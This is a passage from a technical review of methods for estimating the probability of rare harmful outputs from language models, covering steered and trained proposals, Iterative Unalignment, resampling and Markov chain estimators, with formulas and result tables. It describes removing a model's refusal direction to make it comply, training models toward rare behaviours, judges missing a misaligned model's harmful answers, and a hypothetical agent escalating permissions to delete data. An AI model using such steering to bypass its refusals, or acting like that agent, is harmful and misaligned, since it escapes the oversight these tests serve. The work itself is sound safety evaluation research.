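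The steered Qwen model apparently never answered this question harmfully, since any harmful sample would have made the estimate positive rather than zero, unless its weight was too small for the computer to store. Yet a slight rewording of the question had an estimated risk of 0.14. The wording might make that much difference, but the steered model might also have failed to produce harmful answers that the original model could give.

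The Phi-4 figure requires similar caution. An estimate of $5.0\times10^{-12}$ from 1,000 samples would mean that the weights of the harmful samples add up to $5\times10^{-9}$. It is reasonable to conclude that the target model almost never gives the kinds of harmful answer that the steered model gave, but it may give other kinds that the steered model did not give.

### Mistakes by the judge

Estimates from steered and plain sampling can agree even when the judge is wrong, because the same judge scores both. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges make mistakes, and that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful answers its judge doesn't detect.

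A judge's mistakes can also make the two methods disagree. Suppose a model's true risk is $10^{-6}$, but the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000. Plain sampling will measure a risk of about $10^{-4}$, nearly all of it from the judge's mistakes. If half of 1,000 steered samples are refusals, about 95% of runs will contain no wrongly flagged refusal. Those runs may give an estimate near $10^{-6}$, which would look 100 times too low compared with the plain-sampling estimate but would be closer to the true risk.

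In the other 5% of runs, the judge flags a refusal with a weight of about 2 as harmful, and the estimate jumps to about 0.002. A tester should therefore read the samples flagged as harmful that have the largest weights before trusting an estimate. If one of them is an ordinary refusal, the judge has probably made a mistake.

### What a tester needs before starting

Yang and colleagues object that the method needs examples of the behaviour both to build the steering and to tune the proposal, and that finding them can itself be a rare-event problem. The objection is strongest for tuning. If none of the answers generated with random settings is harmful, $\hat L$ is zero for every candidate, so the cross-entropy method cannot rank them.

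Whether a tester needs examples of a behaviour to build the steering depends on the behaviour. The tester can compute the refusal direction without harmful answers, because it comes from the model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The tester does need to check, on a further set of requests, that removing the direction makes the model comply. Persona vectors require answers that show the trait, but a system prompt can usually produce these. Steering may be harder to build for a behaviour such as an AI agent deleting a database without being asked, because a model that deletes it on instruction may be in a very different internal state from one that does so unprompted.

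The method also requires access to the model's weights and activations, which outside testers rarely have for commercial models. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might only require starting the model's answer for it and reading its output probabilities.

All the experiments used fairly small models that answered one message without a separate reasoning stage. The extensions to reasoning models and longer conversations exist only as formulas. In both cases the model writes many more tokens, and the point that determines whether it misbehaves may come late. Switching early might then miss the behaviour, while switching late would make the weights very uneven.

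### The published code and independent tests

The GitHub user rangell published the paper's code in *LMTailRisk* and made the brute-force estimates available to download, so others can test a new method without generating another 15 million answers. The example commands use 100 samples for each estimate, with a limit of 150 tokens per sample for harm and 1,000 for sycophancy. The search for good settings is optional, but rangell recommends it.

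The instructions differ from the paper in two ways that anyone reusing the code should check. They describe the estimator as sequential Monte Carlo, which usually copies promising partial answers and drops others during generation, whereas the paper describes ordinary importance sampling. They also say the estimator uses the brute-force results as importance weights, though in the paper's formulas the weights depend only on the two models' probabilities. This may just be imprecise wording, but if the estimator did use the brute-force results, they couldn't also be used to test it.

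No one seems to have independently replicated the tuned method. Liu and colleagues ran it as a baseline for their own method and measured large errors on some requests. However, their steered samples were harmful only about as often as the target model's, so the test may not have been faithful to the original method.

Pernice and Aranguri separately tested simpler steering in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. Their target model was Qwen 3 4B, and they sampled from a version of it with the refusal direction completely removed. They didn't mix in the target model, switch back to it or tune the steering strength, so every token contributed a probability ratio to the answer's weight.

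They started with 200 requests from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, and kept those the model never complied with in 100 tries. They then split these by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 tries, and tested how well each method could tell the two groups apart. Unlike the StrongREJECT comparison, this test uses the requests that never produced a harmful answer. It also covers risks down to about $10^{-5}$.

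Importance sampling did worse than an alternative that uses no importance weights. Pernice and Aranguri combine the raw token scores of the two models, with a share $a$ for the original model and $1-a$ for the altered one. They measure how often the combined model complies at values of $a$ where compliance is fairly common, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate. They then extend the line to $a=1$ to predict the original model's compliance rate. For example, if compliance falls from 40% at $a=0.5$ to 4% at $a=0.7$, the prediction is about 0.13%. The method separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did, while using up to 30 times fewer answers.

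Uneven weights can't affect this extrapolation, but it isn't unbiased. Its accuracy depends on the line staying straight beyond the measured points. Pernice and Aranguri observed this in their experiments but caution that it may not hold elsewhere. Their score measures only whether requests from the riskier group tend to get higher estimates, so multiplying every estimate by a hundred would not change it. The result therefore shows that the extrapolation ranks requests better than untuned importance sampling, but not which method gives more accurate probabilities.

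## Can a better sampling model be trained?

A better sampling model can be trained, at least for events that are easy to describe to the training procedure. Yang and colleagues' Iterative Unalignment method changes the target model's weights until the event becomes common, while penalising the changed model for moving away from the original. The changed model then serves as the proposal. In tests on GPT-2 Small, about 1,100 samples from trained proposals gave estimates as accurate as those from 92 million samples from the original model, for events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$. Each event was the appearance of a particular token in a short text, which is much simpler than a safety failure.

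### Changing the weights

A steering vector pushes the activations in the same direction whatever the model has written so far, but the ideal proposal makes different changes after different prefixes. Changing the weights can do this, because the weights determine how the model responds to every prefix.

Yang and colleagues use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a standard technique that keeps the original weights fixed and adds small trainable matrices to them. Training all the weights did about as well in preliminary experiments but takes more compute.

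### One training step

Suppose the event is that a token $v$ appears somewhere in an output of $L$ tokens. The proposal starts as a copy of the target model. Each training step works as follows.

1. Draw 128 outputs from the current proposal $q$.
2. Compute a surrogate for each output, which is a smooth quantity that stands in for the event. Here it is the average log-probability of $v$ over all positions:

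$$S(y)=\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\ln q(v\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

3. Compute a penalty for each output. At every position, it compares the proposal's probabilities for the whole vocabulary with those of the target model $p$:

$$R(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{u}q(u\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\,\ln\frac{q(u\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{p(u\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

4. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that increases the average of $S(y)-\beta R(y)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.
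5. Compute the importance weights of the 128 outputs and raise or lower $\beta$ according to how uneven they are.

After 300 steps, the tester freezes the proposal, draws new samples and computes the usual weighted estimate. This estimate doesn't use the surrogate and counts only outputs where $v$ appears.

The surrogate is useful because it gives a training signal before the event has occurred. If $v$ has a probability of $10^{-9}$ at some position, increasing its raw score slightly barely changes that probability. But the derivative of its *log*-probability with respect to the raw score is $1-q(v)$, which is almost 1. Every output can therefore give as strong a training signal for a very rare token as for a fairly common one.

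The penalty limits how much the sampling model can raise the probability of $v$. For a single-token output, we can calculate the best trade-off exactly. If the target model gives $v$ a probability of $10^{-8}$, the optimal sampling model gives it about 0.7% when $\beta$ is 10, 6% when $\beta$ is 1 and 54% when $\beta$ is 0.1.

Each update treats the sampled text as fixed. It makes $v$ more likely after prefixes the proposal already generates, but doesn't directly reward generating prefixes that lead to $v$. For a failure that takes several steps, the surrogate therefore has to score the individual steps. When Yang and colleagues tested events in which three tokens must appear in order, their surrogate scored whichever token was needed next.

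### What the surrogate has to cover

The surrogate should give high values to every important form of the event, but it may also give high values to other outputs. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate for the whole sequence may be hard to write, but one that scores only the delete command would work. The proposal would then produce many delete commands without the necessary permissions, and the final estimate would count these as zero.

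Such false alarms only waste samples. If 2% of the proposal's outputs are real events and their weights are fairly even, about 4,900 samples give a relative error of 10%. Missing part of the event is much worse, because it leads to under-coverage. If an agent can delete the data in two equally likely ways and the surrogate scores only one of them, most runs will give an estimate of half the true risk.

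The surrogate can work well even if it amplifies some forms of the event much more than others. Suppose an output has two tokens, and $v$ has a probability of $10^{-5}$ in the first position and $10^{-9}$ in the second. With $\beta=1$, the optimum raises these to about 5.7% and 2.9%, so it amplifies the second form about 5,000 times as much as the first. About 1,700 samples are still enough for a relative error of 10%, which would take 10 million plain samples. Sampling the second form too often does little harm because it contributes almost nothing to the true probability.

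In a preliminary test of mismatched surrogates, Yang and colleagues trained one proposal to produce the token "connect" and used it to estimate the probabilities of five events. The error was lowest when the event was that "connect" appeared. The error grew when the event required additional tokens, and also when other tokens could satisfy it.

### Why the penalty uses reverse KL divergence

A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's post described how training can go wrong. Suppose a model sometimes insults users, calling some "numbskull" and others "buffoon". Training it to produce more insults might raise the probability of "numbskull" so much that "buffoon" almost never appears in the samples. The penalty has to discourage this kind of concentration on one form of the behaviour.

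The obvious penalty would be the chi-square divergence from the variance formula, but a training batch will usually miss the outputs that contribute most to it. Yang and colleagues instead use the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Within the event, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_E\,\|\,q^*)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_E}\left[\ln\frac{q_E(y)}{q^*(y)}\right],$$

where $q_E$ is the proposal's distribution over event outputs and $q^*$ is the target model's. It is an average over outputs that the proposal produces often, so a batch of ordinary size can measure it.

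In the earlier example of blunt answers and answers with a warning, the true chi-square divergence is about 320,000, but a batch that contains only blunt answers gives an estimate of 0.64, even if the tester knows the true risk. For the reverse KL divergence, the same batch gives 1.61, which is about the true value.

The reverse KL divergence is easier to measure, but it increases only slowly as a proposal misses more forms of the event. A proposal that reproduces only a share $s$ of the event, in the right proportions, has a divergence of $\ln(1/s)$. The divergence is therefore 1.61 when the proposal misses 80% of the event, and only 4.6 when it misses 99%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can't recover forms of the event that the surrogate leaves out.

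When they applied the penalty only to outputs in the event, the method did worse, because early batches contained no such outputs and so the penalty did not limit the first updates. Their penalty $R(y)$ therefore covers every output, and its average over the proposal's outputs is the reverse KL divergence between the complete proposal and the target model. Penalties measured on samples from the target model also failed, because those samples almost never contained the event.

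Among penalties measured on the proposal's own samples, reverse KL, the chosen penalty, gave much more even weights than chi-square in one comparison. Another option reverses the KL divergence at each position, so that the average is weighted by the target model's probabilities. In a profanity test, its pooled estimate was 0.94 times the reference value, compared with 0.98 for the chosen penalty. The evidence against chi-square is therefore stronger than the evidence for this direction of KL.

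### Adjusting the penalty during training

If $\beta$ is too low, the proposal concentrates on a few event outputs and usually gives estimates that are far too small. If it is too high, the event remains rare. The best value depends on the event and changes during training, so Yang and colleagues adjust it after every step:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\max\big\{0.1,\ \beta\,e^{0.01(\rho-\mathrm{ESSr})}\big\}.$$

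Here $\mathrm{ESSr}$ is the effective sample size as a share of the number of samples, and $\rho$ is its target value. Until 10% of the batch belongs to the event, the rule uses the weights of all 128 outputs and a target of 0.005. After that, it uses only the weights of the event outputs and a target of 0.1. The penalty increases if the weights are more uneven than the target allows.

Under the published settings, this rule can lower $\beta$ much faster than it can raise it. $\mathrm{ESSr}$ can exceed $\rho$ by nearly 1 but fall below it by at most 0.1, so $\beta$ can fall by about 1% per step but rise by only 0.1%. Over 300 steps, a $\beta$ of 10 could fall to about 0.5 or rise to about 13.5. The rule can therefore relax a strong initial penalty, but it can do little to correct a proposal that has already concentrated on a few outputs.

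### Results for single tokens

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). Of these, 246 were appearances of a single token, 63 were profanity scores above various cut-offs, and ten involved three tokens. GPT-2 continued the prompt "Once upon a time" for 10, 30 or 50 tokens, and Gemma-2 answered "Tell me a story" with 10 tokens. The single-token events had reference values as low as $10^{-9}$.

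Training made even very rare tokens common. The table gives examples from ten-token outputs of GPT-2 Small.

| Token | Reference probability | Share of proposal's outputs with the token | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | $6.2\times10^{-4}$ | 62% | $6.2\times10^{-4}$ |
| "atten" | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ | 17% | $7.5\times10^{-6}$ |
| "iminary" | $1.8\times10^{-6}$ | 31% | $2.4\times10^{-6}$ |
| "sembly" | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ | 35% | $9.4\times10^{-8}$ |
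| "soDeliveryDate" | $1.4\times10^{-8}$ | 26% | $1.3\times10^{-8}$ |

The last proposal made its token about 18 million times more common, and the reweighted estimate was still within about 11% of the reference value.

The main comparison is how many samples each method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference value. The next table gives the geometric mean of this number over ten events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$.

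| Model and output length | Samples from the trained proposal | Plain samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million |
| GPT-2 Small, 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 1,445 | 135 million |

Yang and colleagues calculated the number of plain samples in the last column from the reference values, without drawing them. That number gives about three expected hits, just enough for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. The accuracy in this comparison is therefore low for both methods. With a fixed budget of 128 samples from the trained proposal, the 95th-percentile error for the 60 GPT-2 events rarer than $10^{-7}$ averaged a factor of about 15.

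The advantage shrinks at stricter accuracy levels, but for these events at 50 tokens it is still more than 20,000-fold at the strictest level plotted, an error of about a factor of three. Across all rarities, the trained proposals needed fewer samples than plain sampling in 230 of 235 single-token comparisons.

### When training pays for itself

These sample counts exclude training, which used 38,400 samples per proposal plus the computation to update the weights. Training for 50-token outputs took about 18 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, a common data-centre chip. Including training, the average total time was about 37 minutes, compared with nearly 25 days for plain sampling, which makes it about 950 times faster. The speed-up was 1,750 times for 10-token outputs and 1,660 times for 30-token outputs.

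The 37 minutes also suggest that the method did badly on at least one of the ten events. Training and 1,103 samples together take only about 18 minutes, so at least one event must have needed far more samples than that average. One event that needed about 60 million samples would explain the gap, as would two that needed about 1.6 million each. A tester without a reference value would not know which events these were.

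For more common events, training takes more compute than it saves. The three-token events show where this changes. The ordered version requires the tokens to appear in a given order, with or without others between them, while the other version accepts any order. All outputs are ten tokens long and come from GPT-2 Small, and the standard is again that 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true value.

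| Tokens | Order | Probability | Plain samples | Samples after training | Gain with all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, people | fixed | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| a, the, king | fixed | $3.0\times10^{-5}$ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| the, was, village | fixed | $5.7\times10^{-6}$ | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| the, was, connect | fixed | $1.2\times10^{-6}$ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |
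| the, was, people | any | $5.1\times10^{-4}$ | 5,927 | 384 | 0.09 |
| a, the, king | any | $2.0\times10^{-4}$ | 15,118 | 384 | 0.23 |
| the, was, village | any | $8.1\times10^{-5}$ | 37,162 | 640 | 0.56 |
| the, was, connect | any | $3.7\times10^{-6}$ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |

These gains imply that training takes about as much compute as drawing 68,000 plain samples. The break-even probability is therefore around $4\times10^{-5}$ for both kinds of event.

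Events whose tokens can appear in any order are harder to sample well. For "the", "was" and "connect", the trained proposal needed 4,096 samples instead of 1,152, although the event is three times as common. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the six orders that the proposal has to cover. The surrogate may also contribute, since it keeps rewarding all three tokens even after they have appeared.

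Testers would also have to train a separate proposal for each event and prompt, whereas Angell and colleagues could use the same settings for a whole benchmark of requests. At risks near $10^{-4}$, training a new proposal for every request would take more compute than plain sampling. Training makes more sense for a few specific failures that a tester expects to be much rarer.

### Trained weights compared with trained vectors

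The success of Iterative Unalignment could come from its flexible proposals or from its training objective. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues used the same objective to train two simpler proposals for GPT-2 Small. One adds a single steering vector to the activations after every layer. The other adds an offset to each token's raw score. Each adds the same numbers at every position.

On 50-token outputs, trained weights saved more samples and gave lower errors than either alternative, and their advantage held up better at stricter accuracy levels. The same pattern appeared when trained weights were compared with score offsets on ten-token outputs from Gemma-2. In the Gemma-2 profanity test, the offsets needed more samples than plain sampling at the stricter levels, while the trained weights still needed fewer.

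The objective and the search method also mattered. Yang and colleagues searched for steering vectors and score offsets without gradients, by trying 128 random candidates, averaging the best 30% and repeating. This helped in some ten-token tests but gave no measurable gain for the 50-token events.

The score offsets did worse, which is surprising because a single offset should be nearly ideal for some token events. Suppose a token has a probability of $10^{-10}$ at each of 50 positions, whatever the prefix. An offset that multiplies its odds by $10^8$ would make it appear in about 39% of outputs with fairly even importance weights, and about 230 samples would give a relative error of 10%. Training may have failed to find such an offset, or the real tokens' probabilities may depend more on context. None of the baselines used a hand-set offset, so it is hard to tell how much of the trained weights'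 advantage comes from the difficulty of the events.

The comparison also doesn't show that trained weights beat the method of Angell and colleagues, because Yang and colleagues didn't run it. They left it out because, they argued, it needs examples of the event. That objection is weak for these tests, since anyone can write a text that contains a chosen token.

### From tokens to real failures

Token events have an unusually good surrogate, because the model computes the token's probability at every position. The profanity events are a little more like a judge's verdict. Their classifier gives every token a fixed weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a score. Yang and colleagues obtained a smooth surrogate by replacing each token's weight with the expected weight at that position.

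At the strictest cut-off, ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small needed 64 samples after training, compared with 34,858 plain samples. However, the event had a probability of about $9\times10^{-5}$, so plain sampling would have taken less compute once training is included. The surrogate also relied on the score being a sum over tokens. A judge that reads a whole answer doesn't score it token by token, so a tester would have to invent a surrogate and hope that it covers every kind of answer the judge would flag.

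Evidence from another method shows why that coverage matters. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimated how often versions of Qwen3-8B write insecure code. They didn't train a special proposal. Instead, they used an earlier version of the model, $p_0$, and a version with more training towards secure code, $p_{-1}$, and reversed the difference between them at every token:

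$$\ln p_k(u)=\ln p_0(u)+k\,\big[\ln p_0(u)-\ln p_{-1}(u)\big]-\ln Z_k,$$

where $Z_k$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $k=-1$ gives the more secure version, and positive values of $k$ make insecure code more common. In one example, 124 of 1,024 samples at $k=4.5$ were failures.

Reichherzer and colleagues first tested short expressions, where the failure takes a single form, such as a plain comparison of two secret strings. Reweighted estimates were typically within a factor of 1.4 of the values from direct counts. They then tested whole functions, which can be insecure in several ways. For each of 12 cases, they measured the share of failures found by plain sampling that also appeared among the amplified samples. When this coverage was at least 90%, the reweighted estimates were still within a factor of 1.4. In one case with no coverage, the estimate was nearly 80 times too low.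 In another, a single rare failure with a large weight made the estimate 11 times too high.

They also estimated the rates without reweighting, by measuring how quickly the probabilities of the sampled failures changed with $k$ and extending that trend back to the original models. In the case where the reweighted estimate was nearly 80 times too low, this method gave 1.3 times the direct count. Over both sets of tests, 37 of 41 of these estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count, although one was about eight times too low. The direct counts are also noisy, with as few as five failures in some cases.

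These proposals had no penalty to keep the weights even, so the results don't show that Iterative Unalignment would fail on the same code. But a surrogate that scored only some kinds of insecure code could cause the same under-coverage. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested their method on insecure code, harmful answers or the actions of an AI agent.

A trained proposal also depends on how the tester defines the event. Liu and colleagues sampled toxic stories with two other proposal-based methods, then lowered the threshold for toxicity and reused the same samples. The error of Angell and colleagues' method grew from 3% under the original definition to 58% under the broadest. Liu and colleagues didn't test Iterative Unalignment, but its errors also grew in the "connect" test when other tokens could satisfy the event. A tester who broadens a judge's criteria may therefore have to train the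 proposal again.

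## How do resampling and Markov chain methods reach rare outputs?

Resampling methods pause the target model several times during an answer, copy the prefixes that look most likely to end in the event, and drop some of the others. Markov chain methods start from a complete answer and repeatedly rewrite part of it, favouring changes that bring it closer to the event. Both can work without a steered or retrained model. In a test on an event with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best resampling result was about as precise as plain sampling with twice as many answers. A Markov chain method has produced estimates as low as one in a hundred trillion, but no independent reference value supports the lowest ones.

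### Copying and dropping prefixes

Liu and colleagues' method, Weighted Ensemble, keeps a fixed number of prefixes, each with a weight. They adapted it from a method that Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other.

1. Start $N$ answers to the query, each with weight $1/N$.
2. Let the target model extend every prefix to the next checkpoint, for example by a fixed number of tokens.
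3. Sort the prefixes into groups whose members seem to have similar chances of ending in the event.
4. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill them by drawing prefixes from the group at random, with chances proportional to their weights. The same prefix can fill several places or none.
5. Divide the group's total weight equally among its places.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those in the event.

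These weights are shares of the total probability, so they always add up to 1. The target model generates every token, and the tester never has to compute an answer's probability. Small differences in the probabilities that different programs compute can distort importance weights, but they don't matter here.

Suppose an answer must pass three points to be harmful, and one in a hundred of the prefixes that reach each point passes it. The query risk is then $10^{-6}$. A tester starts 1,000 answers and groups the prefixes by whether they can still lead to a harmful answer.

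| | Prefixes on course | Their total weight | After copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 10 of 1,000 | $10^{-2}$ | 500 copies of weight $2\times10^{-5}$ |
| Second checkpoint | 5 of 500 | $10^{-4}$ | 500 copies of weight $2\times10^{-7}$ |
| End | 5 of 500 | $10^{-6}$ | |

A typical run ends with about five harmful answers and an estimate near $10^{-6}$. The relative error is about 76%, and plain sampling would need 1.7 million answers to match it. This is an ideal case because the groups perfectly separate the promising prefixes from the others.

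### Why copying and dropping adds no bias

Suppose four prefixes each have a weight of 0.25. Prefix D has begun to comply and has a 50% chance of ending in a harmful answer. A, B and C have begun to refuse, and their chances are 0%, 0% and 4%. Multiplying each prefix's weight by its chance gives 0.125 for D and 0.01 for C, for a total of 0.135.

The tester now gives two places to each group. D fills both places in its group, and each copy has a weight of 0.125, so together they still contribute 0.125. The refusals have a total weight of 0.75, so each of their two places gets 0.375.

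| Places that C fills | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4/9 | 0 |
| One | 4/9 | 0.015 |
| Two | 1/9 | 0.03 |

The average contribution is 0.01, as before. C disappears in almost half of all runs, but it counts for more in the others.

Liu and colleagues prove the general result in the same way. Let $g$ again be a prefix's chance of ending in the event, and sum weight times $g$ over all prefixes. Extending the prefixes doesn't change this sum on average, because a prefix's $g$ is the average of $g$ over its continuations. Resampling doesn't change it on average either. The sum equals the query risk before the first token and the estimate after the last one, so the estimate is unbiased. The groups can be chosen by any rule that uses only what has happened so far, but each must keep at least one place.

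A poor choice of groups makes the estimate less precise. The resampling at one checkpoint adds a variance of

$$\sum_b \frac{W_b^2}{n_b}\,V_b,$$

where $W_b$ is the total weight of group $b$, $n_b$ is its number of places, and $V_b$ is the variance of $g$ among its prefixes. This is zero if all the prefixes in a group have the same chance of ending in the event. The worst mistake is to leave a promising prefix in a group with a large total weight. An answer that begins like a refusal and turns harmful later is a good example, since refusals usually hold nearly all the weight.

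### How to recognise a promising prefix

Ideally, all prefixes in a group would have the same value of $g$, but $g$ is unknown. Liu and colleagues try two substitutes. The first is the score that defines the event, such as a toxicity score, applied to the unfinished text. It works poorly early on, when few prefixes show any sign of the event. The second is the model's own activations, which may contain information about how the answer will continue before the text does. K-means, a standard clustering method, groups prefixes with similar activations.

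Their preferred version uses activations for the early checkpoints and the score for the later ones. A tester without access to the model's internals could use the score alone, if the service lets them continue a given prefix. But they would have to score every prefix at each checkpoint. If the judge is a large language model, this could take more compute than plain sampling, which requires only one verdict per answer.

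Resampling can help only if some prefixes are more likely than others to lead to the rare event. If the event is a particular token that has a probability of $10^{-9}$ at every position, whatever comes before it, no prefix is worth copying, and Weighted Ensemble can't do better than plain sampling. Iterative Unalignment avoids this problem by making the token more likely.

### Learning how promising a prefix is

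Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, also copies and drops weighted prefixes, but it tries to learn $g$. The "twist" is a trained function $\psi$ that estimates how likely a prefix is to lead to the event. It can guide the choice of the next token $v$ through

$$q(v\mid\text{prefix})\propto p(v\mid\text{prefix})\,\psi(\text{prefix}+v),$$

which has the same form as the ideal proposal, with $\psi$ in place of $g$. The twist also determines which prefixes the method copies. The weights correct for both uses, so a poor twist makes the estimate less precise without biasing it, provided that $\psi$ isn't zero for any prefix that can lead to the event.

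The main difficulty is training the twist. Yang and colleagues point out that for a yes-or-no event, training requires examples of answers in which the event occurs, and these may be too rare to find. They left the method out of their comparisons for this reason.

### A test on toxic stories

Liu and colleagues compared Weighted Ensemble with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with the steered proposals of Angell and colleagues. Their main test used TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million parameters trained on children's stories. The prompt describes a girl who finds a huge old cabinet in her living room and tries to open it. The rare event was a continuation that a classifier scored as highly toxic.

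The reference probability of $1.24\times10^{-5}$ was estimated from 1,048,576 plain samples. Each method was allowed 14,336 samples per estimate, and according to the paper, the results cover 40 runs. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the estimates. A gain of 2 means plain sampling would need twice as many samples for the same spread.

| Method | Spread | Runs with an estimate of zero | Gain |
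|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | $2.9\times10^{-5}$ | 84% | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, layer 4, then score | $2.0\times10^{-5}$ | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, layers 3 and final, then score | $2.1\times10^{-5}$ | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Weighted Ensemble, layer 3, then score | $2.9\times10^{-5}$ | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | $4.8\times10^{-5}$ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | $7.0\times10^{-5}$ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
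| Steered proposal | $3.7\times10^{-5}$ | 10.9% | 0.63 (calculated) |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | $4.3\times10^{-5}$ | 12.5% | 0.47 (calculated) |

The paper gives gain figures only for Weighted Ensemble, so the table's values for the two rival methods are calculated from the reported spreads and the standard error of plain sampling. The same calculation reproduces the paper's figures for Weighted Ensemble. By this measure, the best version of Weighted Ensemble did as well as about 31,000 plain samples, and both rivals did worse than plain sampling.

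The paper emphasises a different measure, the distance between a method's average estimate and the reference value. This was 1% for one version of Weighted Ensemble, 10.5% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 34.7% for the steered proposal. These differences could easily be due to chance, because the average over 40 runs has a standard error of about 26% for that version of Weighted Ensemble and 47% for the steered proposal. The reference value is also based on only about 13 toxic stories, so it has a relative error of about 28%.

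The spreads are better evidence but still noisy, because one or two very high estimates can largely determine them. The shares of zero estimates for Weighted Ensemble also don't fit 40 runs, which would give multiples of 2.5%, but they would fit 34. The gain of 2.16 is for the best of several versions, so it probably overstates what a tester would get by choosing a version in advance.

However, the gains may understate how useful these methods are to someone who only wants the order of magnitude of a rare output's probability. Plain sampling would find no toxic stories in most runs, while the best Weighted Ensemble version failed to find any in only 2.9% of runs. The quantile log error would measure this benefit directly, but the main results don't include it.

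A high hit rate doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. In the version that grouped prefixes only by score, 97.3% of the final stories were toxic, but the estimates were less precise than those from plain sampling. Many of the stories probably shared most of their text, so they contained much less information than the same number of independent stories. Effective sample size didn't reveal the problem. It was about 750 for both this version and the best one, and 4,085 for random groups, which had the largest spread.

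### Tests on harmful requests

The second set of tests used StrongREJECT requests, with 1,024 samples per estimate and five runs. The table gives average estimates for Llama-3.1-8B. The reference values come from 10,000 plain samples, and the third column gives the relative error calculated for plain sampling with 1,024 samples.

| Request category | Reference | Error of plain sampling | Weighted Ensemble | Steered proposal | Twisted |
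|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 19% | 2.23% | 1.79% | 1.18% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 16% | 3.19% | 2.13% | 0.79% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 62% | 0.31% | 0.57% | 0% |

Weighted Ensemble, here using final-layer activations followed by the score, came closest to the reference for all three events. But two of the events have probabilities above 1%, where plain sampling with the same budget is already adequate. For these two, the Weighted Ensemble estimates had a slightly larger spread than plain sampling would have. For illegal goods, the spread was less than half that of plain sampling, equivalent to a gain of about five, although five runs are too few to measure spread well.

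The competing methods' errors are too large and consistent to be due to chance alone. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no harmful answers about illegal goods, although the unmodified model gives one in about 400 tries. A method designed to make the event more common should not do worse, so its twist was probably badly trained. Liu and colleagues ran all the methods themselves. Their steered samples were harmful less often than ordinary ones in the first two categories, and only slightly more often for illegal goods (0.39% against 0.25%). A better comparison would have each method's own developers tune it and would use events rare enough for plain sampling to fail.

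### Changing the definition of the event afterwards

A tester may later broaden the definition of harmful to include milder answers. In the test of reused samples mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues used another TinyStories prompt, about a rhinoceros in a forest, and lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 in three stages. All probabilities in the table are in units of $10^{-5}$.

| | Score of at least 5 | At least 4.5 | At least 4 | At least 3 |
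|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference value | 4.39 | 6.58 | 12.2 | 28.9 |
| Weighted Ensemble, layer 4, then score | 4.23 | 6.77 | 12.1 | 28.5 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 4.41 | 6.95 | 11.8 | 33.0 |
| Steered proposal | 4.53 | 5.25 | 7.79 | 12.1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 4.72 | 5.53 | 7.65 | 11.3 |

All the methods did well on the original event. On the broadest event, Weighted Ensemble's estimate stayed close to the true probability, while the other two methods' estimates were less than half of it.

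Weighted Ensemble has an advantage here because its final samples represent everything the target model can write. The total weight of any set of outputs is an unbiased estimate of its probability, even if the tester defines the set later. A proposal aimed at the original event may rarely produce the outputs the new definition adds. Liu and colleagues prove that the ideal proposal for the original event never produces them. Real proposals usually can, so estimates from their reused samples are still formally unbiased but suffer from under-coverage.

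This test favoured Weighted Ensemble because lowering the threshold on the same score adds only slightly less toxic stories, and grouping by score already keeps many of those. If the tester instead asked how often the stories reveal a person's address, the toxicity groups would help little. Resampling might have dropped most of the relevant prefixes, and the estimate could be less precise than one from plain sampling.

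### A Markov chain over complete answers

A Markov chain is a sequence of random steps in which each step depends only on the current state. Dorman and colleagues use complete answers as the states. Their method needs a numerical score $\phi(y)$ that is high for the outputs of interest. The chain samples from a tilted version of the target model,

$$p_b(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{b\,\phi(y)}}{Z(b)},$$

where $b$ is the strength of the tilt and $Z(b)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The paper writes the tilt with the opposite sign.) Each step works as follows.

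1. Pick a random position in the current answer and delete everything after it.
2. Let the target model write a new ending.
3. If the new answer scores at least as high as the old one, keep it. Otherwise, keep it with probability $e^{b[\phi(\text{new})-\phi(\text{old})]}$, and return to the old answer if it fails.

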